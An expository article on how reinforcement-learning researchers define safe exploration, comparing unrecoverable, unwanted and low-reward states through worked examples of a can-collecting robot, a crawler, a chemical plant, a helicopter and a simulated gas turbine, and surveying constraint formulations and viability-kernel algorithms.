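# Defining safe exploration: unrecoverable states, unwanted states and reward

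## Exploring agents and the informal criterion of unrecoverable and unwanted states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores what just happened, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total over the long run. At first it does not know what its actions will do, so it has to try some of them. A bad action in a video game loses a few points, but on a real machine it can destroy the machine and sometimes harm nearby people or objects. Safe exploration is the part of the field that deals with this problem, and its researchers do not all define "safe" the same way.

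### A can-collecting robot as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe an agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. The university lab exercise *Markov Decision Process* gives the example of a mobile robot that collects empty soda cans and runs on a rechargeable battery. Its state, meaning a complete description of its situation at one moment, is its charge level, high or low. In either state, its possible actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge at its home base. Each step brings a reward, which is 0 most of the time and −3 when the battery runs out.

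The model also includes dynamics, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The "Markov" assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The agent's task is to find the policy with the largest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less.

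Suppose, using invented numbers, that searching earns a reward of 2 per step, waiting earns 1 and recharging earns 0. A search on a high battery leaves it high with probability 0.8 and low with probability 0.2. A search on a low battery has a 0.05 probability of draining it completely. If that happens, the robot gets −3 instead of 2, and someone has to carry it to the charger, where it starts again with a high battery.

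A cautious policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. The robot then spends five sixths of its steps with a high battery and earns an average reward of about 1.67 per step. If it always searches, it spends a fifth of its steps with a high battery and four fifths with a low one, and its average reward is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 3) = 1.8. The reckless policy therefore earns more, even though someone has to fetch the robot about once every 25 steps. The penalty for a dead battery would have to be larger than about 6.3 for the cautious policy to earn more. Whether a rescue every 25 steps is acceptable depends on who has to fetch the robot and what else they have to do, which the reward doesn't take into account.

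The only states in this model are high and low charge. The modeller chose to represent a dead battery only as a reward of −3 on the transition from low to high, not as a state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, allows a state to consist of raw sensor readings, symbolic descriptions of the objects in a room, or, in part, memories of past sensations. Any definition of safety in terms of states therefore depends on what the modeller includes in them. If the modeller leaves the dead battery (or the vase in the hallway) out of the state, a rule about which states to avoid cannot cover it.

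### Why an agent must explore, and what random exploration costs

The robot does not know any of these probabilities at the start. If it searches once on a low battery, runs flat and never tries again, it will never find out that such searches succeed 19 times in 20. To find out, it has to keep taking actions that look second-best, which is called exploration. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defines it similarly, as taking actions that do not seem ideal on current information but that help the agent learn about its environment. Exploration is dangerous because the agent does not understand the consequences of these actions well.

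The simplest way to explore is at random. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, finds an optimal policy in any finite Markov decision process if it has unlimited time and a partly random policy. This guarantee requires trying every action in every state repeatedly, including actions that break the robot. Suppose a robot works beside a staircase and, on one time step in ten, picks at random among three actions, one of which drives it over the edge. It then has a 1 in 30 chance of falling at each time step, and its chance of getting through 100 time steps is (29/30)¹⁰⁰, or about 3%. The risk remains even if the robot has already learned that the edge is bad, because the random choice ignores what it has learned.

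*Robot reinforcement learning safety in real world applications* (Robohub) attributes the difficulty of deploying learning robots to the conflict between random exploration and safety limits that the robot must never break. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) points out that a legged robot is inherently unstable and will very likely fall while it learns, and the falls can damage it. Training in simulation helps to some extent. Exploration can also harm more than the learner, as García and Fernández (2014) include damage to "any other system" among the results of trial and error.

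The theory behind many exploration algorithms assumes that no state is unrecoverable. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, trace the algorithms' guarantees to an assumption of ergodicity, which means that any state can eventually be reached from any other by following some policy. Every mistake is then temporary, and an agent can explore by heading for whatever it has visited least. Moldovan and Abbeel object that most physical systems would break before any reasonable amount of exploration had taken place. Pecka (2016), in *Safe Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, adds that common algorithms sometimes also assume that somebody can restart the environment, like a game.

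People rarely explore this way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. It takes little prior knowledge to see which is safer. An agent without such knowledge has to get it, perhaps from human demonstrations, and somebody has to decide what the agent should be careful about.

### The criterion and its rider

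Under an informal criterion from robotics, exploration is safe if the agent avoids unrecoverable and unwanted states. An unrecoverable state is one from which no available policy leads back to an acceptable condition. An unwanted state is one that the people responsible do not want the agent to enter, whether or not its reward is low.

The qualification about reward is needed because reward is meant to tell the agent what people want, but may not do so fully. People usually write the reward with the task in mind, before anyone has seen how the agent behaves. The can-collecting robot earns the same reward for a can whether or not it knocked over a lamp to reach it. It also earns nothing for recharging, even though that is about the most harmless thing it does.

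Some work does not separate safety from reward. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) divides the literature into two main ways of modelling safe exploration, one of which treats reward as the sole objective. Safety is then necessary for maximal reward but not sufficient, since an agent that stays safe may still be useless. This holds only to the extent that the reward accounts for disasters. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) uses a more general form, with an objective f(x) to maximise and separate safety functions that must stay at or above thresholds, sⱼ(x) ≥ hⱼ, where x may be a state, an action or a whole policy. It also describes a common special case in which the safety function and the objective are the same, so "unsafe" just means "scores below h" and safety is no longer separate from the objective.

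### What "and" means

The criterion is also ambiguous. "Avoid unrecoverable and unwanted states" could mean that the agent must avoid a state if it has either property, or only if it has both. The difference matters, for example, for a kitchen robot that earns points for dishes served and dishes washed, with more points for speed. In the table, "recoverable" means that someone can put things back as they were just before the state arose.

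| What the robot does | Recoverable? | Wanted? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads the dishwasher | Recoverable | Wanted | High |
| Waits for water to boil | Recoverable | Wanted | Low |
| Leaves the fridge open to fetch things faster | Recoverable | Unwanted | High |
| Spills flour on the floor | Recoverable | Unwanted | Low |
| Cracks eggs for an omelette | Unrecoverable | Wanted | High |
| Pours spoiled milk down the sink | Unrecoverable | Wanted | Low |
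| Cooks with the wine kept for an anniversary | Unrecoverable | Unwanted | High |
| Burns the dinner | Unrecoverable | Unwanted | Low |

If a state must be both unrecoverable and unwanted to count as unsafe, the robot has to avoid only the states in the last two rows, and it may leave the fridge open all day. If either property is enough, the robot may only load the dishwasher and wait for water to boil, so it cannot crack an egg. A rule against low reward would be no better, since it would ban waiting for the water and permit the anniversary wine.

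Published definitions differ on whether unsafe states are unwanted, unrecoverable, or either. In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a policy is safe if it keeps the system out of a given set of failure states, whether or not those states are recoverable. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues describe unsafe states as physically undesirable, but they define a state as safe if the agent can get back from it to a state already known to be safe. Kim and colleagues explicitly count a point as unsafe if it violates either a safety constraint or ergodicity, which they define more narrowly than textbooks do. Their ergodicity requires that the agent can reach the point through safe points only and can get from it, again through safe points, to some member of a given safe set.

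With that last detail, making an omelette need not count as unsafe, because the robot only has to get back to some acceptable state, and a kitchen with an omelette in it can be one. So the "either" reading is workable, and probably the better one, provided that "recover" means returning to a set of acceptable states and not to the exact state before. But someone has to define that set, and doing so involves much of what people want or don't want. Whether a state is unrecoverable therefore depends partly on which states are unwanted.

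There is still a reason for the criterion to cover both unrecoverable and unwanted states. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents an algorithm that learns an unknown safety constraint while it explores, starting from states and actions known to be safe. The agent must both satisfy the constraint and remain able to return. If it checked only whether the next state is allowed, it could enter one from which every further move is forbidden. An ability to return is also not enough, because the agent might do something terrible before it returns.

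### Who does the wanting

Whether a state is unwanted depends on who is judging it, and people differ. Hillel Wayne gives an example from ordinary software in Computer Things' *Illegal vs Unwanted States* (2026). Engineers would like to rule out flights with more bookings than seats, because they can end with more passengers on board than seats. The airline wants the extra bookings because it expects some passengers not to turn up. With a learning robot, the interested people may include the designer, the owner, the person who does the fetching and the neighbour, and the criterion doesn't specify whose objection counts.

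Wayne calls a state "illegal" if the system should never be in it, which is close to what the robotics criterion means by "unwanted". He uses "unwanted" for a state the system may enter but should not stay in, such as an overbooked flight, which the airline has to sort out before boarding. In logic, the condition for an illegal state is "always not P". The condition for an unwanted state in Wayne's sense is "always, eventually not P", which allows the system to stay in the state for a long time as long as it gets out. The word "avoids" could mean either condition, so it doesn't distinguish a robot that must never touch a hot stove from one that must not block the corridor permanently.

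Sometimes it is clear which states people don't want, but the agent lacks that information. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives the examples of a robot that drives into a ditch and an agent that writes an embarrassing email to one's boss. Both states are unwanted, but only the first is fully recoverable, since a tow truck can retrieve the robot.

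### What counts as recovery, and how certain it must be

Whether a state is recoverable also depends on who is available to help. The robot in the ditch may have no policy that gets it out by itself. If it were alone on another planet, that would make the state unrecoverable, but a nearby tow truck could pull it out at some expense. Similarly, the can robot cannot recover from a dead battery by itself, but a person can easily help it. Recoverability also depends on cost and time. The returnability condition in Kim and colleagues' survey usually allows the agent several steps to get back, and a designer has to choose how many.

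Definitions of safe exploration can also differ in how they treat chance. Classical ergodicity requires only that the probability of getting from one state to another is above zero, so a state with a one-in-a-million chance of return would pass. At the other extreme, a designer could demand certainty. In their 2014 overview of safe exploration in robotics, Pecka and Tomáš Svoboda judged absolute safety apparently unachievable in a continuous and random world. If they are right, nobody can take "avoids" literally, and each definition has to include a probability.

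TU Berlin's lecture slides *Safe Learning* (2024) distinguish three strengths of constraint. A hard constraint must always hold, a chance constraint must hold with at least some chosen probability, and a soft constraint may be violated, but with a penalty. For a chance constraint, the designer must also specify what period the probability covers. A 99.9% chance of staying safe at each step, for example, gives the agent only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps without a failure.

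Safe exploration can also be defined more exactly by counting failures. Kim and colleagues give the agent a budget of unsafe trials, after which it has failed and must stop. The budget is zero for many of the algorithms they review. It can be fairly large when the failure is the crash of an expensive computer simulation, which costs money but hurts nobody. They also separate safety constraints from feasibility constraints, such as design requirements. A trial that breaks a feasibility constraint produces something of no practical use, with no serious consequences, while a trial that breaks a safety constraint may wreck the equipment or kill someone, even if its result is useful. Definitions of safe exploration have varied with the application because the machine involved affects which failures are unsafe and how many are acceptable.

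## Three machines that need three definitions: a crawler, a chemical plant and a helicopter

In a 2011 workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel proposed three definitions of safe exploration, each suited to a different machine. The paper has the same title as their 2012 paper on ergodicity.

A crawler robot exploring an earthquake site must not get stuck in the rubble. It has to stay in one connected part of the state space, so that it can always get back to where it started. Moldovan and Abbeel assume that its goal also lies in that part, since otherwise it could not reach the goal and return.

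A chemical plant varies its process during production to cut costs. Its managers already know settings that work reasonably well. Exploration is safe if the plant's expected revenue still covers its expenses.

A robot helicopter practises variations on an aerobatic manoeuvre it learned by watching an expert. Experienced pilots write down ranges of pitch, roll, yaw, position, velocity and rate of turn within which it would land safely if its control were shut down. Exploration is safe if the helicopter stays within those ranges.

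None of this has to hold with certainty. The user chooses the required probability, and Moldovan and Abbeel accept a small chance of a crash because they think nobody can rule out all accidents. If no way of exploring is safe enough, the agent stops trying to explore and does whatever is safest, which for the plant means earning as much as it can.

Only the plant's definition uses reward. A crawler can have a high score and still be stuck, and the pilots' ranges cover only the helicopter's position and motion. The plant's owners have decided that low reward is what they want to avoid, so the informal criterion's qualification about reward makes no difference for them.

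### Each definition on the other machines

The chemical plant can usually go back to its old settings tomorrow, whatever it tries today. A rule that it must be able to go back would forbid an explosion but allow a year of losses. Including the company's bank balance in the state makes bankruptcy count as unrecoverable, but the rule would still allow the company to lose almost all its money.

The crawler's rule forbids crashes, because a crashed helicopter cannot get back into the air by itself. But the rule requires only that some policy leads back, and an expert might be able to pull out of a steep dive near the ground when a helicopter that is still learning cannot. Applying the rule would require a model of the helicopter's dynamics accurate enough to show which dives it can end, and those dynamics are what it is trying to learn. The pilots' ranges avoid this problem because they don't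 depend on the learner's skill. They also concern recovery, in a way, since a state passes if one particular policy, doing nothing, ends in a safe landing. This is a stricter test than the crawler's.

Nobody could write a similar list of ranges for the crawler. An expert can say how far it may tilt before it rolls over, but a tilt limit would not exclude a pit with a level floor. Whether the crawler can climb out depends on rubble that nobody has seen yet. If the expert listed only places that the crawler can certainly leave, the list might contain little more than its current position.

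A list of safe states works well for the plant's chemistry. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) includes chemical plants among the systems whose pressure must stay under a limit at every step, because exceeding it even once may cause an explosion or a leak. However, a plant can respect every pressure limit and still lose money, or cover its expenses while running at an unsafe pressure. The revenue floor therefore defines which experiments are acceptable to the plant's owners, but someone living next door would want a different definition.

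A revenue floor does little to protect the crawler. If it earns one point for each room it maps and the floor is 10 points, it could map 12 rooms, fall into a hole it can't leave, and still meet the floor. Moldovan and Abbeel also intend the floor for systems that already have a reasonably good policy, and nobody has one for an unfamiliar ruin.

In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) compared learning methods on a simulated helicopter that had to hover near a target. They recorded crashes and total reward over 5,000 learning episodes, and each crash incurred a large negative reward.

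| Method | Crashes while learning | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| García and Fernández's method, medium risk | None | −180.1 million |
| García and Fernández's method, high risk | Few | −75.7 million |
| Evolutionary method | Considerably more | −71.3 million |

A floor of −100 million on total reward would reject the only one of the three that never crashed and accept the other two. A floor of −200 million would accept all three. No floor would accept only the one that never crashed, because it has the lowest total reward. A larger penalty for crashing might reverse the order, but somebody would have to work out how large.

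### One formula for all three

Moldovan and Abbeel found that all three definitions fit one formula. The agent should choose the policy that solves

maximise E_μ[Σ R] subject to E_σ[Σ R] ≥ b

Both sums are taken over the same agent's states and actions, but μ and σ are two separate ways of assigning rewards and dynamics. Under μ, the agent earns a bonus for discovering things, while under σ the reward measures safety and b is the lowest total allowed. Because the two are separate, a designer can restrict any exploration method that uses such bonuses to policies that are safe under any of the three definitions.

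They tested the formula with the crawler's definition. A simulated agent explored a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. It could go down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it could see only the squares next to it. Its bonus for a move was proportional to the number of unseen squares the move would reveal. The safety sum was the probability that it would make only moves it could eventually reverse, and b was 1. With the bonus alone, the agent entered a region it could not leave. With the floor as well, it waited to go down a drop until it had seen a way back, and it explored the whole connected area around its starting point.

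The R in the constraint is a number that the designer attaches to each step to measure safety. It need not be related to the task reward, although the formula makes everything look like reward, even the ability to return. For the crawler and the helicopter, the safety sum is a probability, so b is a number such as 0.99. For the plant, the sum is revenue and b is an amount of money.

If a run counts as 1 when it is safe and 0 when it is not, the average over runs is the probability of safety, so a floor of 0.99 means a 99% chance of staying safe. A floor on average revenue doesn't set the probability of covering expenses in this way. Suppose the floor equals the plant's expenses of 100, and its engineers have two equally plausible models of the process, one predicting revenue of 160 and the other 50. The average is 105, so the plant satisfies the constraint despite an even chance of failing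 to cover its expenses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes a stricter version that would rule this out by requiring the expected return to reach the floor with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is small.

The shared formula does not provide a shared definition of safety, because the designer still has to choose σ and b. Those two choices contain everything that distinguishes a stuck crawler from an unprofitable plant. The formula would work equally well if the designer used them to require a minimum number of left turns.

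The three machines do share a method of calculation, though it is a hard one. Moldovan and Abbeel showed that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to solve every case exactly. If the dynamics are known, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. They used this simpler case to find approximate solutions to the general problem.

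### Known and unknown, error and non-error

To use any of the three definitions, a designer needs some initial knowledge, such as the safe ranges or a set of profitable settings. García and Fernández started from a controller that was safe but far from optimal, which they called the baseline behaviour, and they classified states in two ways.

One classification concerns how an episode ends. In an error state, the agent's control ends with damage or injury to itself, the learning system or something else. In a non-error state, in their sense, its control ends normally. Most states are neither, because the episode is still going on. For the helicopter, the error states have numerical limits:

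- a velocity above 5 metres per second along any main axis
- a position more than 20 metres from the target
- a rotation faster than two full turns per second around any main axis
- an orientation more than 30 degrees from the target orientation

These limits mark a crash, whereas the pilots' ranges in the 2011 paper have to leave enough room for a safe landing.

The other classification is based on the agent's experience. A state is known if it lies within a set distance of a state in the agent's memory, and unknown otherwise. García and Fernández assign a risk of 0 to every known state and 1 to every unknown state, regardless of how dangerous the state actually is.

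The agent begins by copying the baseline controller until it can do the task from memory. It then makes small random changes to the actions it remembers. When it strays into an unknown state, the baseline controller takes over until the agent is back in a known one. If the episode goes well, the agent adds the new states to its memory, so the known region can grow.

This approach assumes that no known state is an error state. Many unknown states are harmless too, and the agent has to enter some of them to improve. Known states can also be unsafe if the dynamics are noisy. In a simulated parking task, the copied policy produced no collisions at a low level of exploration. García and Fernández then tripled the random noise in the car's steering and turned exploration off. The car kept hitting the wall because the noise pushed it out of the known states.

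### Safety without physical harm

The damage in an error state can be financial. In another of their tests, the agent ran a company in a business simulator, choosing prices, advertising expenses and other variables in competition with five other companies. The error state was bankruptcy, which occurred if losses exceeded 10% of the company's net assets. The setting that earned the most over 100 episodes also led to some bankruptcies, while a more cautious setting led to none. A floor on average earnings would have the same weakness here as in the plant example.

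In their 2015 survey, García and Fernández note that safety "does not necessarily refer to physical issues". Their definition of safe reinforcement learning covers any problem where the agent has to perform reasonably well, keep within safety constraints, or both. The plant's revenue floor therefore counts as safety even if nobody could get hurt. The definition also covers a tax collection system at the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance, which had to learn within legal, business and resource constraints.

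Often the risk is simply that returns vary. The survey repeats an example with two policies. The first has an expected return of 311 + 2γ, where γ is the discount factor, but returns 44 + 2γ in the worst case. The second always returns 310 + 2γ. An agent that maximises expected return chooses the first, while one that guards against the worst case chooses the second, which lowers its expected return by 1 but raises its worst-case return by 266.

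Some researchers measure this kind of risk by the variance of the return, or how widely it spreads around its average. García and Fernández object that variance penalises unexpectedly good results as much as bad ones. Variance can also be low when the danger is high, and would be zero for a helicopter that crashed in exactly the same way every time.

### Definitions in current use

Researchers have not settled on one definition since then. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call "safe RL" a "heavily overloaded" term and find four meanings: performing consistently, keeping within constraints, having the right objective, and allowing humans to intervene. They report that recent work more often uses definitions based on constraints.

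*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) looked for a general definition of risk and found none. It counted 178 risks in 72 papers from 2017 to 2022. The largest groups were hazard states (36), which are bad to enter but let the agent continue, and death states (32), in which the agent fails at its task. These correspond roughly to the unwanted and unrecoverable states of the informal criterion. In 148 of the 178 cases, the agent itself was the main thing at risk.

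Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common ways to formulate a safety constraint. In each, the agent maximises reward subject to the constraint. "Cost" is a number that measures how unsafe a step is, separately from its reward. The table leaves out discounting, and its examples about a self-driving delivery van are invented.

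| What has a limit | How the limit applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | On average | Brake wear averages at most 5 units per trip |
| Time in unsafe states | On average | The van averages at most 2 seconds per trip in the cycle lane |
| Ever entering an unsafe state | With a maximum probability | At most 1 trip in 1,000 enters the cycle lane |
| Cost at each step, with a changing limit | On average at each step | Speed at each point, averaged over trips, is within the local limit |
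| Total cost | With probability 1 | No trip uses more than one battery charge |
| Cost at each step, with a fixed limit | With probability 1 | The van never exceeds 30 km/h |
| Cost at each step, with a changing limit | With probability 1 | The van never exceeds the local speed limit |

Limits on average total cost are the most common constraints, according to Kushwaha and colleagues. The plant's revenue floor can take this form if cost means the shortfall from the highest possible revenue. The helicopter's ranges fit the two rows about unsafe states. Wachi and colleagues prove that some of these constraints can replace others. For example, the average number of steps in unsafe states is never less than the probability of entering one, so keeping the average below 0.01 also keeps the probability below 0.01. The reverse does not hold, since an agent with a 1% chance of entering an unsafe state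 and then staying for 100 steps averages one unsafe step per run. As in 2011, none of these conversions helps a designer decide which states are unsafe.

In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel made the crawler's definition, the ability to return, their general formulation of safety. It is not among the seven, and Wachi and colleagues mention it only among the approaches they left out of their framework. Some algorithms combine it with a safe set, including the one in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. That algorithm finds the states that allow a return by starting from a set of safe states and repeatedly adding every safe state from which one action leads into the set.

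Wachi and colleagues advise choosing a constraint according to how much safety the problem needs, since constraints that must hold with probability 1 usually reduce the reward. The designer must also decide when the constraint has to hold. The 2011 formula maximised exploration and applied the safety floor while the agent explored. Most newer formulations maximise the task's reward, and many algorithms for them aim to satisfy the constraint only after learning has converged. Of the surveyed algorithms that learn by acting under a limit on average total cost, only DOPE guarantees safety during training. The others guarantee it only after convergence, when most of the exploration is over, or not at all.

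## A gas turbine: high-reward states from which damage cannot be avoided

The chemical plant's revenue floor applied to an average, so good days could make up for bad ones. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and two colleagues at Siemens also defined harm as low reward, but they set a limit on every step. Their example was a gas turbine. Operators want as much power from a turbine as possible, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming can damage the machine. A learning agent has to find out how much fuel it can use without ever causing heavy humming.

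### Fatal, supercritical, critical and safe

The definitions all build on one number, a safety threshold τ:

- A transition is fatal if its reward is below τ. An action is fatal if it has any chance of causing a fatal transition.
- A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow. An action is supercritical if it has any chance of leading to a supercritical state.
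- A state is critical if it is not supercritical but offers at least one fatal or supercritical action. An action is critical if it is neither fatal nor supercritical but may lead to a critical state.
- A state is safe if it is neither critical nor supercritical, and an action is safe if it is not fatal, supercritical or critical.

In a critical state, the agent can still avoid damage, but one wrong action can make it unavoidable. A policy is safe if it takes only safe actions in safe states and gets from any critical state to a safe one in a finite number of steps, none of them fatal.

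Under these definitions, a state is supercritical if even the best policy leaves some chance of damage, such as 1 in 1,000, whereas in a dead-end every policy is certain to lead to the bad outcome. In a simulation without randomness, like the one at Siemens, supercritical states and dead-ends are the same.

### Two states in the BurnSim simulation

The simulation, BurnSim, has two state variables, fuel f and humming h. At each step the agent lowers the fuel by 0.05, keeps it or raises it by 0.05, within a range from 0 to 0.95. If f′ is the new fuel level, the new humming and the reward are

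h′ = max(2f′h, f′/5)

r = 4f′² − ((h′ − f′/5)/5)²

The first part of the reward grows with fuel, and the second is a penalty for humming above f′/5, the lowest possible level of humming. The threshold τ is −1.

Humming grows at each step when fuel is above half and shrinks when it is below. Running steadily at half fuel with minimal humming earns a reward of exactly 1 per step. The optimal policy averages 1.166 per step, so it must sometimes go above half fuel, then come back down before the humming grows too much.

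Suppose a step ends at f = 0.9 and h = 4. Its reward is 3.24 − 0.58, or about 2.66, more than twice the optimal policy's average. If the agent then cuts the fuel to 0.85, humming rises to 6.8 and the reward falls to about 1.13, which is still nearly the optimal average. If it cuts the fuel again, to 0.8, humming reaches 10.88 and the reward is about −2.04, which is fatal. The table gives the reward on the second step for every pair of actions.

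| First action | Then lower fuel | Then keep fuel | Then raise fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower fuel | −2.04 | −2.30 | −2.58 |
| Keep fuel | −2.94 | −3.29 | −3.67 |
| Raise fuel | −4.05 | −4.51 | −4.51 |

All nine are below −1, so the state is supercritical. Raising the fuel earns the most on the first step (1.41) but has the worst outcome, while lowering it earns the least on that step.

The warning signs can be much weaker than this. At f = 0.9 and h = 0.8, the reward is about 3.22 and the humming is only a fifth as strong. But the agent can cut the fuel by only 0.05 per step, and the humming keeps growing until the fuel is down to half. Even if the agent cuts the fuel at every step, the reward drops to −1.18 on the seventh, and no other sequence of actions lasts longer. With fuel at 0.9, the agent can avoid damage only if humming is below about 0.73.

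Harm is defined here as low reward, but the states that make harm inevitable can have some of the highest rewards in the simulation. An agent that avoided only the states where it had seen low rewards would not avoid these high-reward states.

### The safety function and the backup policy

An agent therefore needs to judge an action by what can happen after it. Hans and colleagues used two components to do this. One is a backup policy that, like García and Fernández's baseline controller, takes over in unfamiliar states. Existing plants often have a suitable controller. The ready-made one for BurnSim raises the fuel if it is at 0.4 or less and otherwise lowers it. The fuel ends up alternating between 0.4 and 0.45 with minimal humming. This is safe, but the average reward of about 0.73 is well below the optimum.

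The other component is a safety function, which estimates the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took a given action and then followed the backup policy. Engineers would struggle to write this function in advance, so the agent fits one to the data it has collected, in this case a quadratic function of fuel and humming. This lets the agent estimate the danger of actions it has never tried. The estimate depends on the backup policy, so a poor backup policy makes harmless actions look unsafe.

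If a plant has no safe controller, the agent has to learn a backup policy from recorded data. Ordinary reinforcement learning could produce a bad one because it maximises a total, and rewards of 3, 3 and −2 add up to more than 1, 1 and 1. Hans and colleagues therefore altered the Bellman equation, the standard equation that relates the value of an action to the values of the actions that can follow it:

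Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the lowest reward still to come if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. The inner minimum compares the reward of this step with the lowest reward after it. The outer minimum assumes the worst possible next state s′. Under this equation, the rewards 3, 3 and −2 have a value of −2, so the agent prefers 1, 1 and 1. For f = 0.9 and h = 4, the best achievable value is about −60, because humming increases almost tenfold before the fuel is back at half. Any constant lower than every possible reward also solves the equation, so the calculation has to find a less trivial solution.

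The agent also expands the explored area gradually. The starting state has level 0. A state first reached by trying an action gets a level one higher than the state before it, while a state first reached under the backup policy gets the same level as the state before it. The agent tries every action the safety function allows at one level before moving to the next. It returns to states with untried actions by planning a path through states it already knows.

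Hans and colleagues ran two experiments, one with the ready-made controller and one with a backup policy learned from a teacher's run of 324 transitions. Neither produced a fatal transition, and both explored much of the area that can be explored safely. The second covered less, because the short teacher run gave a weaker backup policy and the agent ruled out actions too early.

They then used the collected data to compute policies. Dynamic programming, which calculates values directly from the observed transitions, gave average rewards of 1.164 for the first experiment and 1.132 for the second. Neural Fitted Q-Iteration, which estimates the values with a neural network, reached the optimal 1.166 in both. Exploring the smaller area therefore reduced the reward by at most 3%.

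But BurnSim is an easy test, with two variables and no randomness. Hans and colleagues left random dynamics, larger state spaces and errors in the safety function as open problems. The patent on the method lists Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues as inventors. It covers real operation as well as simulation, and gas turbines in particular.

### What if the reward leaves out the humming?

The method works only if the reward accounts for the harm. Suppose the engineers had rewarded only power, with r = 4f′². The reward could never fall below zero, so no transition would be fatal and every state would count as safe under the safety function. The agent would run at a fuel level of 0.95 and earn 3.61 per step, while humming would nearly double each time, from a minimal 0.19 to more than 100 within ten steps.

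Even when the reward includes humming, extra power can offset it. A humming level of 8 is fatal at half fuel, where the reward is −1.50. At a fuel level of 0.95, the reward for the same humming is 1.17, about the same as the optimal policy's average. If humming of 8 damages a combustion chamber, it is hard to see why burning more fuel should make it acceptable. BurnSim's threshold is a limit on the reward, so any omission or trade-off in the reward carries over into the definition of safety.

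The definition used for the crawler, the ability to return, would not fix this because BurnSim's state has no variable for damage. However bad the humming gets, the agent can cut the fuel below half and wait for the humming to die down, so every state counts as recoverable under that definition. Someone has to specify the damage separately.

### Marking harm without the reward

Several papers from 2026 do that and keep the rest of the idea. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) starts from a list of fail states and uses no reward. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) also uses a set of failure states. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) uses a constraint function that is positive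 in forbidden states, and *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses a safety cost. For the turbine, each of these could be a simple limit on humming.

In all four, the next criterion is whether some policy can still avoid the harm, as in the definition of a supercritical state. They differ in how certain this has to be.

| Work | A state passes if some policy avoids harm… |
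|---|---|
| Schmalz and Jain | whatever outcomes its actions have |
| Yang and colleagues | under every outcome that the agent's model still allows |
| Wang and Zhang | forever, with probability 1 |
| Eisele and colleagues | for a set number of steps, with probability at least 1 − δ |

Eisele and colleagues limit the number of steps because the random disturbances in their setting have no upper bound, which makes guarantees over an infinite number of steps impossible.

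States from which damage can be avoided are often called viable, a term from viability theory, a branch of mathematics. Yang and colleagues use the term "feasible zone" for a set of state-action pairs, because a state may allow some actions and not others. Papers use the word "safe" less consistently. Suppose the limit on humming is 10. At f = 0.9 and h = 4, the turbine is below the limit but will exceed it within two steps. Eisele and colleagues would call this state safe but unviable, while Schmalz and Jain would call it unsafe.

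### Working backwards from the harm

If the dynamics are known, an algorithm can find the viable states by elimination. Wang and Zhang start with all states that don't violate the constraint. They remove every state where no action is certain to lead to a remaining state, and repeat until there are none left to remove. With BurnSim's original threshold, the algorithm would remove the state at f = 0.9 and h = 4 in the second round and the one with humming of 0.8 in the seventh. The states that are never removed form the viability kernel, the largest set in which the agent can stay forever.

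Schmalz and Jain do something similar with the numbers 0 and 1. Every fail state has the value 1, and the value of any other state is

V(s) = min over a of max over s′ of V(s′)

where s′ ranges over the possible results of action a. This is close to the altered Bellman equation for the turbine, with a yes or no in place of an amount of reward. Their aim is to check policies that have already been trained. They look for faults, steps at which a policy moves from a state where failure is avoidable to one where it is not. This is useful because the fault can come long before the visible failure, as with the turbine that reaches a reward of 3.22 seven steps before damage.

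The calculation can take a lot of time or memory. Working backwards from every fail state takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions, but Schmalz and Jain's test problems had so many fail states that the computer ran out of memory. An older algorithm, TarjanSafe, searches forward from the state being checked. It is often fast, but in bad cases it follows every path separately, and a problem with 62 states in 30 layers can have more than a billion paths. Schmalz and Jain's own algorithm, iPI, starts with a candidate policy and changes it only where it turns out to be unsafe, which avoids the exponential worst case. It solved almost all the test problems within a second, including some with up to 80 variables.

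These problems have separate, countable states. For a continuous quantity such as humming, a common approach is to divide the range into a grid. However, *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that standard grid methods for viability can classify unsafe states as safe.

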